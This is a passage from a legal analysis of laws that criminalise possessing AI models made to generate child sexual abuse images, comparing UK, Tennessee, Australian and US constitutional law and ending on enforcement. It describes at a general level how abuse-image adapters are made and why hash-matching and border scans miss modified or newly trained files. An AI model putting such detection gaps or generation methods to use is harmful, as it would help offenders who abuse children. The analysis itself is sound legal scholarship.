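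*Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) reached opposite results on two reverse burdens. The Lords thought it fair to make a drunk man in charge of a car prove that he was unlikely to drive it. But they reduced the burden on a person accused of belonging to a banned terrorist organisation, who had a defence if he had joined before the ban and taken no part since. He might find that very hard to prove, and could face up to 10 years in prison even if he was blameless.

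Section 46A(3) falls somewhere between these cases. Its five-year maximum is well below the life sentence in *Lambert*, and a person can explain what he knew about his own files more easily than the police can discover it. Parliament has also long used a similar defence for possessing indecent photographs of children. But unlike a photograph, a weights file doesn't reveal what it does when its holder looks at it. The question is therefore almost the same as in *Lambert*, where it was whether the defendant knew what was in his bag. That is a good argument for the lighter burden, at least when the file came from an ordinary website, though a court could reasonably reject it.

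### A file with the wrong name

Suppose a man downloads 300 art adapters in one compressed folder. One of them generates abuse images, but somebody has given it a harmless name. He never loads it, and two years later the police find it while investigating something else.

In Tennessee, the prosecution must prove that the watercolour enthusiast acted "knowingly". Applying that word only to having the file would be strange, since he could then go to prison for a mistake about its name. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a federal law on child abuse films. On the most natural reading, "knowingly" applied only to acts such as shipping a film, but the Court held that the defendant also had to know that the performers were minors. Tennessee's courts don't have to follow that ruling when they interpret their own statute, but its reasoning fits that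 statute too. He should be acquitted unless the prosecution can prove that he knew what the adapter was for.

In England, once section 46A is in force, he would have to prove his ignorance. He could probably do so if he still had the web page describing the folder and the file's date showed he had never changed it. Proving it would be harder if the website had closed and his browser had deleted its history.

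Suppose the jurors think there is a 40% chance that he is telling the truth, although real juries don't assign numbers. Under a full reverse burden they must convict, because he hasn't shown that his account is more likely than not. Under the lighter burden they must acquit, because a 60% chance that his account is false falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. They would acquit in Tennessee for the same reason.

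Suppose he got the folder from a forum full of people discussing child abuse, but honestly believed the harmless label. An English jury could convict him if it decided that he had cause to suspect otherwise. A Tennessee jury would have to find that he actually knew, though it might well disbelieve him because of where he got the folder.

A third version shows a gap in the British Act. The man downloads the folder from an ordinary site, loads the adapter, sees at once what it is for and deletes it within the hour. He can plead ignorance for the time before he ran it, but not for the time between running it and deleting it. The Act also protects a person who received the file without any request and "did not keep it for an unreasonable time", but this man requested the folder that contained it. His lawyer could argue that he asked for watercolours, not a CSA image-generator. That is a fair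 reading of the Act, but a court could read it differently.

A website in his position would be safer, because a host that promptly removes a user's file once it learns what the file is keeps its protection, even if it had reason to suspect earlier. There are practical reasons to be lenient with a host that holds millions of files, but few reasons to be harsher on a private person who deletes a file as soon as he learns what it is. Parliament could easily extend the unsolicited-file defence to cover him.

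### Punishing a plan

Another way to protect ignorant holders is to punish possession only when the holder intends to commit a crime. Section 5.06 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour to possess an "instrument of crime" with the purpose of using it criminally. An instrument of crime is anything specially made or adapted for criminal use, or anything criminals commonly use that is possessed in circumstances that don't rule out an unlawful purpose.

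The adapter holder would be guilty under this rule if the prosecution proved both what the file was for and that he meant to make illegal pictures with it. The watercolour enthusiast would not be guilty, even if he had strong reasons to be suspicious. But the rule might not cover the illustrator if she decided to make abuse images with her unaltered model. Nobody made that model for crime, and a court might not accept that criminals commonly use it, because so many other people use it too.

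Section 6 of England's Fraud Act 2006 avoids this problem. It covers possessing "any article for use in" fraud, including a program or electronic data, and even an ordinary laptop can qualify. The prosecution must prove that the holder intended someone to use the article for fraud. The maximum sentence is five years, the same as under section 46A. A similar law on abuse images could cover the illustrator once she had made her plan, without covering people who have the same model but no such plan.

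Intention is hard to prove, but Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes the prosecutor's task easier. Section 57, the offence Duff complains about, punishes possessing an article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose, with up to 15 years in prison. The accused has a defence if his purpose was innocent, and section 118 of the Act expressly places only an evidential burden on him. Section 46A has no similar provision.

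In *R v Zafar* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited section 57 by requiring a direct connection between the article and the intended acts of terrorism. It quashed the convictions of several young men who had extremist material on their computers. A prosecutor who found an ordinary language model on the computer of someone with extreme opinions would therefore need to connect the model itself to an attack, perhaps through a saved conversation about a target.

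Section 58 covers collecting or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and people can go to prison under it without having any terrorist purpose. In *R v G; R v J* (2009), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove that the accused had the record, knew he had it and knew what kind of information it contained. The information must also be designed by its nature to give practical help to terrorists, so a train timetable doesn't count, even if a bomber might use one.

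G, a prisoner with a serious mental illness, collected information about explosives and said he did it to provoke the prison staff. The Lords held that this couldn't be a "reasonable excuse" under section 58, because an excuse must be objectively reasonable, whatever the accused's illness led him to think. They also rejected an earlier ruling that any purpose unconnected with terrorism would be enough.

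Section 58 is a poor fit for someone who holds a language model. Even if weights can be a record of information, nobody designed the model to help terrorists, and the holder may not know that it contains information that would help them. The case against him would be stronger if someone had fine-tuned the model on bomb-making manuals. If the holder knew about that training, he would need a reasonable excuse for keeping the model, and curiosity might not be enough.

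### People who know exactly what they have

Knowledge requirements don't protect the tester, because she knows what her file can produce and what its maker wanted, probably better than the adapter holder does. If the law doesn't require criminal intent, she needs a defence based on her reason for having the file.

Section 46B of the Act protects anyone who proves that they acted "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime", anywhere in the world. They don't have to work for the police or ask anyone first. The UK government's factsheet gives the impression that a private researcher needs official permission, because it mentions defences for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, and the power to authorise testers.

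The tester's work on detection gives her a good chance of proving this defence. A contract, a record of her experiments and strict controls on who can open the file would help. An enthusiast who says after his arrest that he was developing a detector, but has no detector to show, would be much less convincing.

Other honest holders may have no defence, such as a historian of technology who keeps the file as a record of how offenders used early image models. Section 46A has no general defence of "legitimate reason". According to the UK government's text, the same Act lets people charged with possessing the new categories of illegal pornography avoid conviction by proving such a reason, as can people in Scotland charged with possessing a manual on abusing children. A case for the pornography offences also needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP), the head of the prosecution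 service, before it can begin, but a case under section 46A does not.

Judges and juries already have to assess whether someone had a "legitimate reason" to possess abuse images, and it's unclear why they couldn't do the same for the models that make them. Still, there is a reason to be strict, because the term is vague and an offender might invent an excuse.

### Permission to test

A tester who runs the file and produces an abuse image may be guilty of making it, even if she was allowed to have the adapter. The older law has a defence for preventing or detecting crime, but she would have to prove that making the image was necessary for that purpose. A developer checking its own general model faces the same risk. In a Lords debate in November 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government accepted that testers "could be liable to prosecution" for images they create.

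Its answer is the Technology Testing Defence in sections 111 and 112. These let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including the section 46A offence and the main offences of making and possessing abuse images. The bill originally allowed regulations only for tests connected with image-generators. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that the government widened the power to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

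A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, says ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The regulations can set conditions and fees for an authorisation, and make it an offence to break the conditions. A large developer could easily manage this, but a small university group might not, especially if it wanted to test a model soon after release.

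The government has had the power to make these regulations since 29 June 2026, but does not appear to have used it by early December. Both Houses must approve a draft first, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament. Until then, nobody can rely on the new defence.

Even after that, it might not fit the tester well. The Act covers work done in connection with testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone made or adapted it to do so. That describes an examiner studying a suspicious adapter, but the tester already knows what her adapter is and wants to find out whether her detector works. A court might accept that her work is connected with testing the adapter, but the regulations should cover it explicitly.

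The list of offences also leaves out terrorism. A researcher who tests a language model for bomb-making advice would have to rely on section 58's reasonable-excuse defence, which since 2019 has expressly included academic research and journalism. A company's safety team would have to argue that its work is a reasonable excuse too. That argument should usually succeed, but the team would have no official authorisation.

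### The tester in America and Australia

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford University, has argued that American law discourages developers from testing whether their models can produce abuse images. A tester who generates one may have committed a serious crime, and good intentions are not a general defence. Federal law protects someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them, but a proper safety test might require hundreds. Developers can instead test only whether a model produces certain lawful images and infer whether it could produce abuse images, but they risk missing that ability.

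Pfefferkorn wants Congress to protect companies that test in good faith. Offenders might falsely claim to be testers. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring people to register before a test and keep the results secure, which would make a false claim much harder to invent after an arrest.

An American ruling from October 2026 gives the tester little protection. In *United States v. Anderegg*, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects the private possession of AI-generated abuse images at home. Gullon-Scott (2026) writes in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain* that the protection applies only if the images show no real person and never leave the house. The tester's adapter depicts a named child, and she probably shares her results with colleagues.

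She seems to be guilty in Tennessee simply by keeping the adapter, if its maker designed it for abuse images. She has it knowingly, and the offence as worded makes no exception for her work. Her statements about detection would be relevant evidence, but they wouldn't change what the tool was designed for. She would have to rely on the prosecutor not charging her, or on an exemption elsewhere in state law. The adapter holder, who may know much less about the same file, would be harder to convict.

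Under Chaney's Australian bill, the tester would need a minister's written approval for her research before she downloaded the adapter, unless she was working for law enforcement. If a colleague handed it to her on a disk, she would apparently need no approval.

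## Whether weights are illegal images or protected speech

Some models built to produce abuse images might already be illegal to possess, because the law on those images covers certain computer data as well as finished pictures. The US Constitution, however, protects the private possession of some obscene pictures, and it may also protect possession of a model that makes them.

### Data that can become a picture

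Section 7 of Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978 treats electronically stored data as a photograph if it is "capable of conversion into a photograph", and it has a similar rule for pseudo-photographs. Section 2256(5) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code likewise covers stored data that can be converted into a visual image, as well as undeveloped film. Under these rules, a person who keeps abuse photographs on a disk cannot defend himself by arguing that the disk holds only numbers.

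A weights file is also electronic data, and running it can produce a picture. Read literally, these laws would treat any model that can draw an illegal picture as an illegal picture, but they would also cover almost any other file. Suppose someone subtracts each number in a holiday photograph from the matching number in an illegal picture of the same size and saves the differences in a third file. Anyone who adds that file to the photograph gets the illegal picture back. The photograph is therefore capable of conversion into an abuse image, as is every other file of that size, given the right differences.

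No court would convict anyone for having the holiday photograph, since all the illegal content is in the file of differences. Possession should depend on where the picture's content comes from. An ordinary image file contains all of it, and the program that displays the file adds nothing. When a general model draws an illegal picture, it combines things it learned separately with the user's request and random noise. The picture didn't exist until someone asked for it, so the illustrator doesn't possess it merely because her model could produce it.

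### Memorised pictures

The argument is different if a model has memorised a picture, meaning that it can reproduce that picture from its training data almost exactly. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested a popular image model for this. They took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in its training data, generated 500 images from the caption of each, and found about 100 near-copies. That is a tiny share, even though these were the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised.

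A court could use a similar test, in which an examiner repeats a request with different random noise. If the model has memorised a picture, it keeps producing that picture; otherwise the result changes each time. A short caption can't specify all the detail in a photograph, so the repeated detail must come from the weights.

Memorisation is more plausible in an adapter than in a large model. A 5-gigabyte model trained on 2 billion pictures has 2.5 bytes per picture, too little to store even one word of description. A 100-megabyte adapter trained on 50 pictures has 2 megabytes per picture, more than many photographs take up. The adapter therefore has enough room to store its training pictures, though this doesn't prove that it has done so.

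An adapter also works much like the file of differences, because the program adds the adapter's corrections to the base model's numbers. Suppose an adapter trained on images of Olivia's abuse makes an ordinary base model reproduce one of them. If the base model can't do this alone, the content comes from the adapter, and there is a good argument that the adapter is already an illegal photograph in Britain and an illegal visual depiction in the United States. But the argument doesn't apply to a model that only makes new pictures, and the adapter holder's file may have memorised only lawful images, such as a school photograph.

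The illustrator's model could, by chance, have memorised an abuse image that developers failed to remove from the training data. She would still have a strong defence, because she doesn't know the image is there or how to retrieve it. In *R v Porter* (2006), the English Court of Appeal held that a person no longer possesses deleted images if he can't retrieve them.

The UK government evidently thought existing law did not cover fine-tuned models, since it justified section 46A by saying such models were not illegal. By then, section 7 had for about 30 years covered data that could be converted into images. The government's opinion doesn't bind a court, but a judge might hesitate to find that Parliament had created an offence it didn't need.

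The classification also affects the sentence. Making an indecent photograph of a child carries up to 10 years in prison, twice the maximum for making a CSA image-generator. Until section 46A is in force, that charge may also be the only one available against someone who has a purpose-built model but no images. An appeal over an adapter that reproduces a known abuse photograph would settle whether section 7 covers memorised pictures, but prosecutors will have less reason to bring such a case once they can use the section 46A offence.

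### Two copyright rulings

In November 2025, courts in two copyright cases considered whether weights contain copies of their training data. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image model. Getty dropped a key part of its case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which a company could not lawfully bring into the country.

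The High Court accepted that an infringing "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, 2025), so a weights file could qualify in principle. But the judge, Joanna Smith, rejected Getty's claim because Stability AI's weights had never contained or stored a copy of a copyrighted work. She described them as purely the product of patterns and features learned in training (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

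A week later, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had shown that OpenAI's language models could reproduce song lyrics. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the models' output and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a summary of the case, the judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models and ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany.

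German law lets developers copy works to assemble training data, but the Munich Regional Court held that this exception doesn't cover the training itself, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*. The legal commentator Jakub Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook an incidental effect of training for copying and stretched the word "reproduction" too far.

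The rulings conflict less than they seem to. Smith rejected Getty's claim because the model stored no copies, while the Munich judges ruled for GEMA because they found that the models did. Under either approach, an adapter that reproduces a photograph of Olivia's abuse could count as a copy of it, but a model that only makes new pictures would not. A criminal court would need stronger proof of memorisation than a civil one, but repeated near-copies of a known photograph might well provide it.

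Both cases are under appeal. OpenAI's is before Munich's higher regional court. Getty's was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if no copy was made. The judge who gave permission to appeal thought this could have far-reaching effects on AI models. But even if Getty wins with this argument about how a model was made, it will not follow that weights are photographs, because section 7 depends on what data can be turned into.

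The European Union's highest court may rule on what models produce before it rules on their weights. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models give infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. A ruling on answers would not by itself decide whether the weights contain a copy of the infringed work.

### What Americans may keep at home

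If weights aren't illegal images, a legislature needs a new offence to punish possession. In the United States, that offence must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech but not obscenity. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test, a work is obscene if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and, taken as a whole, appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

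The government can generally punish people for selling or sending obscene material. But in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that it can't punish a man for keeping obscene films in his own home. Georgia said it was protecting his mind, and the court answered that a state has no business telling a man alone in his house what to read or watch. The court also rejected the argument that such films might lead people to commit crimes. It said a state could no more ban possession of the films for that reason than it could ban possession of chemistry books because readers might make illegal liquor.

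In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the court refused to extend this right to a man with four sexual photographs of real adolescents, because Ohio was trying to protect the victims rather than his mind. The court accepted that a ban on possession could reduce demand for such pictures, and added that it encourages people to destroy the ones they have. It also noted that the pictures permanently record a child's abuse and that abusers use them to seduce other children.

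In 1996 Congress also banned images that merely appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, including computer-generated ones. The Supreme Court struck down this ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made with real children. The government had argued that abusers could use such images to seduce children and that the images encouraged pedophiles to abuse children. The court replied that the state can't ban speech merely because it might encourage a crime at some indefinite future time.

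The government also argued that virtual images sustained the market for real ones. The court found this implausible, because few producers would risk prison for abusing children if virtual images would sell just as well. Finally, the government argued that prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The court answered that the state can't suppress lawful speech just because it resembles unlawful speech.

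In 2003 Congress passed a narrower law, section 1466A, which covers obscene images of minors even if the minors don't exist. This law is at issue in *United States v. Anderegg*.

### The Anderegg case

In October 2023 Instagram's parent company reported that someone had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated abuse images. The sender had also told the child how he made them. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. The Justice Department alleges that he installed a publicly available image model on his laptop, added components that let it produce more explicit pictures, and made thousands of realistic images of young children. Prosecutors concede that the images they charged him over show no real child.

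Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a child under 16 and possessing them. A district judge dismissed only the possession charge. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously upheld the dismissal. Anderegg can still go to trial on the other three charges.

The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the computer had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the model from the internet. Writing for the court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Lee (2026) was not persuaded. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the government admitted that its possession charge rested only on what Anderegg had at home. The court also refused to limit *Stanley* to obscene material about adults, because *Stanley* depended on the privacy of the home.

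The government's remaining arguments resembled those the Supreme Court rejected in *Free Speech Coalition* in 2002. The appeals court had misgivings about rejecting them again, now that AI images can look just like photographs, but it was bound by the earlier decision. That decision allowed that the result could be different with evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct" link between virtual images and abuse, but the government offered none in this case.

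The ruling leaves section 1466A in force and protects Anderegg only from the charge of keeping these images at home. It also binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, not in Tennessee, which is in a different circuit.

The law on pictures now looks roughly like this.

| Type of picture | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | The state can punish it | The state can punish it (*Osborne*) |
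| Innocent picture of a real child, altered to look sexual | The Supreme Court has not decided; some appeals courts have allowed punishment | Same |
| Obscene picture of an invented child | The state can punish sharing; the charge for making such pictures at home still stands in *Anderegg* | Protected, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Sexual picture of an invented child that is not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

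### Training data and the request for review

Judge Lee also wrote a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. In it, reproduced in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), he raises an argument the government had not made. Because some training data has included real abuse images, he says, demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones, and *Osborne* allows a state to act against that market.

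PACT, a child protection group, also points out in its response to the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, that even if an AI image shows no identifiable child, the model that made it learned from existing pictures. But most of the pictures that general models learn from are lawful, so this fact alone doesn't connect a model to abuse.

Lee's argument fits some models much better than others. Someone who trains adapters on abuse images has a reason to look for more of them and may pay for them. The developers of general models had no use for the abuse images in their data. A possession offence limited to models trained on real abuse images would therefore have better support in *Osborne* than one covering every model that can produce similar images. Lee thought the record in Anderegg's case was too limited to decide the point.

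The government had 90 days, until 23 November, to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, unless it sought a rehearing or got more time. No such request seems to have become public. Two scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the issue. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the scale of AI-generated material at least warrants reconsidering the Court's 2002 reasoning. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also thinks the Court needs to clarify the law.

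### From the picture to the generator

Nobody charged Anderegg with possessing a model. If someone in his position were charged in Tennessee, his lawyer could argue that *Stanley* protects possessing the model as well as the pictures. The state's main reason for banning the model is that it produces pictures, so if he may keep the pictures, it is hard to see why he should go to prison for keeping the model. An unused model is also one step further from any abuse than a finished picture. And the Supreme Court has protected the means of speech before, when it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983.

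The prosecutor has a good answer. *Stanley* protects reading and watching, but a generator makes new material, and the charge against Anderegg for making his images still stands. A state that can punish someone for producing obscene pictures can presumably ban a tool designed to produce them. The *Stanley* court also said its ruling left states free to ban possession of other things, such as drugs, guns and stolen goods.

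The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but it depends on the production charge, which the Seventh Circuit did not review. If a higher court held that people may also make obscene virtual pictures at home for their own use, the case for banning the tool would be much weaker.

Even if the prosecutor is right, the offence has to be limited to tools for making pictures that the state can ban. *Free Speech Coalition* protects non-obscene sexual images of invented children, and the making of them. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to create "patently offensive" simulated sexual activity, but that is only one part of the obscenity test, and the bill as filed doesn't mention another part, serious artistic value. A defence lawyer could argue that the law covers a tool for making protected films, though a court might save it by reading the rest of the test into it.

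The adapter holder is in a weaker position than Anderegg, because his file reproduces a real child's likeness. The Supreme Court noted in 2002 that altered pictures of real children affect those children's interests, but it didn't rule on such pictures. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had put his grandchildren's faces on pictures of adults having sex. If that man had no right to those pictures, the adapter holder can hardly rely on *Stanley* to keep a tool designed to make similar ones. The tester couldn't rely on it either, for the same reason.

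American legislatures could largely avoid *Stanley* by punishing the download instead of the possession, as Chaney's Australian bill does. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that the right to keep obscene material at home doesn't include a right to import it, even for private use. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has rejected a First Amendment challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene cartoons of children who don't exist. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to hear his case. A ban on downloading would not cover someone who trained an adapter himself, but the state could also ban making one.

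The clearest test would be a prosecution for possessing a model at home where police found no images, the model depicted no real child, and its maker had not trained it on abuse images. Tennessee could already bring such a case. If the Supreme Court upheld a conviction on those facts, it would be hard to argue that *Stanley* protects any purpose-built model.

### Code as speech

A holder might also argue that the weights are themselves speech, whatever they produce. The argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the American government required a licence to publish encryption programs online because foreigners could download them.

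The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules so that he could publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In the well-known case *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that source code, the text that programmers write, is expression. The court withdrew that opinion when it decided to rehear the case, so the opinion is not binding. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

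*Junger v. Daley* (2000) matters more here because it comes from the Sixth Circuit, which includes Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But source code also makes a computer do things, and the court thought the government could regulate that function under a less demanding test. The government would have to show that its rule furthered a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricted speech no more than necessary.

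The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *Lawfare* in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers can read source code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. He thinks people share weights mainly so that computers can run them, and that the encryption cases don't protect sharing for that purpose.

One objection is that nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, and the First Amendment surely protects a recorded song. But the song was already in the file when the musician shared it, whereas the developer of a general model has not chosen what it will later write for a stranger. The comparison works better for a model tuned to argue for a political view, since a ban on that model might be an attempt to suppress the view. This example is consistent with Rozenshtein's claim, because he denies only that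 there is a general right.

A related question is whether a model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025) describes this as the first such ruling. Even if other courts decide that chatbot output is protected, a right to receive it would not automatically include a right to possess the model that produces it.

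Lawsuits over files for printing guns could have made it clearer whether weights are protected speech. In 2013 the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take its files off the internet, and the company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it put them back while the case continued, because the possible harm to national security outweighed the harm to the company. The court didn't decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and several states then sued to stop the company from publishing. Nearly all of this litigation concerned distribution, whereas the Australian laws on gun blueprints also punish possession.

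In the language-model holder's case, a court would probably have to distinguish the text his model produces from the actions it can carry out. A law that covers the model because it can break into a company's network targets a function, so the easier test in *Junger* may apply. If the law covers the model because it can produce instructions for making a weapon, the ban depends on the content of the model's output, and a court would likely apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive way of serving it.

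The comparison with chemistry books in *Stanley* would also help him. Federal law punishes people who teach bomb-making or distribute instructions for it only if they intend the lessons to help with a violent crime or know that the recipient plans one. A ban on keeping a model that could give the same lessons would be much broader. The government could reply that a model, unlike a book, can adapt its advice and correct an attacker's mistakes. The strength of this reply depends on how much models help in practice.

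Courts might not address these arguments until a legislature enacts a capability test and someone challenges it. The Sanders–Casar bill would probably draw a challenge quickly, because it covers possession and many companies rely on the kinds of models it might ban.

### Britain and Europe

The British and Tennessee laws may fare differently in court even though they cover similar models. Gullon-Scott writes that the constitutional protection behind *Anderegg* has no real equivalent in the United Kingdom. The British ban on abuse images also covers pictures kept at home, even those of invented children, so a court there doesn't have to explain why someone may keep the pictures but not the model.

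Britain protects expression and private life through Articles 10 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Both allow restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. In 2001 the English Court of Appeal held that the ban on making indecent photographs of children was compatible with both articles. In *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint from a Finnish artist who had downloaded abuse images and exhibited them to show how easy they were to find. The Finnish courts had convicted her but imposed no punishment.

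If a protest against abuse images doesn't outweigh the ban on them, the adapter holder is unlikely to persuade a court that section 46A violates his freedom of expression. Even if he succeeded, a British court couldn't strike down the Act. It could read section 46A more narrowly if the wording allowed, or declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave any change to Parliament. His better argument under the Convention is about the burden of proving his ignorance.

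The language-model holder has a much better argument about expression. *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) arose after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, because one page insulted the memory of Atatürk. A doctoral student lost access to his own academic website. The European court held that this violated Article 10, partly because the Turkish judges had not considered whether a narrower measure would be enough.

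A British ban on general language models would similarly take a lawful tool from many people because a few might misuse it. The government could answer that an engineered pandemic is far worse than an insulting web page, and that European judges give states considerable freedom where lives are at stake. But the government would still have to explain why a licence, or a law against possessing a model with intent to attack, would not be enough.

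## Whether a ban can be enforced and what it would prevent

A possession offence can prevent harm in two ways. Police can find and seize the files, or people can delete them for fear of being caught. There is little evidence yet of either effect for AI models, and what is available comes from investigations of abuse images and from earlier bans on possessing other things.

### How police learn that someone has a model

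Police found Anderegg only because he had sent pictures to a child on Instagram. According to the opinion that Law.co reproduces, Instagram's owner, Meta, reported the message to the CyberTipline, an American service run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the report led to a search of his home and devices. If he had kept his pictures to himself, Meta would have had nothing to report.

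British platforms now have a similar duty. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes regulations that require certain online services to register with the agency and report the child abuse content they detect. In November 2026 the government announced further duties for pornography sites. The announcement, DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), says platforms must remove offenders as soon as they share such material. These rules concern what people share, so they will not expose the adapter holder if he shares nothing.

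Someone who downloads an adapter for generating child abuse images might expose himself to police, because he usually has to get it from another offender, who may keep records or turn out to be an undercover officer. The UK government cites an intelligence assessment that contact between offenders almost certainly underlies the vast majority of online child abuse offending. In February 2025 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests after Danish police caught a man who sold access to AI-generated abuse images. His website led investigators to 273 suspects. Those customers had paid for images, but police could trace people who download adapters through a supplier in the same way.

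Police will probably find most models by accident, while searching a computer for illegal images or investigating the abuse of a child. Prosecutors will usually have another offence to charge in those cases. If they don't, they can fall back on charging possession of the model, and Dubber objects to using possession offences this way.

Recent prosecutions have concerned images. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) describes a federal charge over altered images that investigators recovered from a man's phone. Tech Times UK's *Mall Worker Used Grok AI To Turn Photo of Teenage Girl* (2026) reports that police in Pennsylvania allegedly found both AI-generated abuse material and secretly recorded videos on seized devices. The first man allegedly used an app, and the second allegedly used a chatbot that people normally use online.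 It is possible that neither man had any model weights, so a ban on possessing them might have added nothing to either case. Global News' *Calgary man accused of possessing thousands of A.I. child pornography images* covers another case over images and reports that Alberta has seen several AI-related charges in about 18 months.

### Fingerprints for files

A seized computer may hold a million files, so investigators use software to compare them with lists of known illegal ones. The software compares hashes, which are short codes that a fixed calculation produces from each file's contents, so renaming a file doesn't change its hash. One common type has 256 binary digits, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different codes, so two different files will practically never share one.

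Changing a single digit in the file completely changes its hash. For pictures, engineers have partly solved this problem with perceptual hashes, which depend on a picture's visible pattern and so stay nearly the same if someone shrinks the picture or saves it at lower quality. But a newly generated picture isn't a copy of anything on the list, so neither kind of hash will find it.

An ordinary hash can recognise an exact copy of a known adapter, whatever its label, so a website could use one to block new uploads of an adapter it had already removed. But further training changes the hash, even if the pictures the adapter produces look much the same. Converting the file to another format also changes the hash, even when done innocently. Perceptual hashes don't help, because weights have no visible pattern to compare.

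An examiner could instead compare the numbers in two adapters, since a slightly altered copy should stay close to the original. This would not reliably find a new adapter that somebody else trained on the same child's photographs, because its numbers could be quite different. To find one, the examiner has to run the model or study its internal activity.

### Scanning devices at the border

The British border scan is a matching system of this kind. Its database holds millions of files from earlier police investigations. If it finds a match, it alerts the officer without showing the picture.

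In trials, more than 80% of people agreed when officers asked to examine their devices. Of the 44 devices examined, 70% (about 31) produced what the UK government calls actionable intelligence, a third of which was relevant to child protection. The National Crime Agency and the police rated the results as high value.

That is a high yield, but the government doesn't explain how officers chose the travellers or what counted as actionable. If they mostly approached people already under suspicion, we can learn very little from the result about other passengers. The sample is also small, so even for similar travellers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 82%. The people who refused may also have had the most to hide.

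The government doesn't say whether any of the 44 devices held a model. A scan that finds no match can't rule one out, but a match can lead to an arrest and a full examination of the device, during which police may also find a model.

This makes the scan better at catching makers than holders. Someone who trained an adapter on known abuse images may still have them on his laptop, where the scan would recognise them, but it could miss someone who only downloaded the finished adapter. Yet prosecutors can already charge the maker over his images, so they need the new offence more for holders.

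The Crime and Policing Act also lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it contains evidence of abuse material. Refusing without reasonable cause is an offence and leads to seizure and a full forensic download, which could reveal a model that the scan would miss. But a tip that a traveller has a model but no images might not justify the demand, because officers must suspect evidence of abuse material.

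### From the file to a conviction

Once police have the file, the prosecution must prove possession, the adapter's purpose and, in Tennessee, the holder's knowledge. A download record may help prove possession and knowledge, but the case will often depend on what an examiner can establish about the adapter's purpose.

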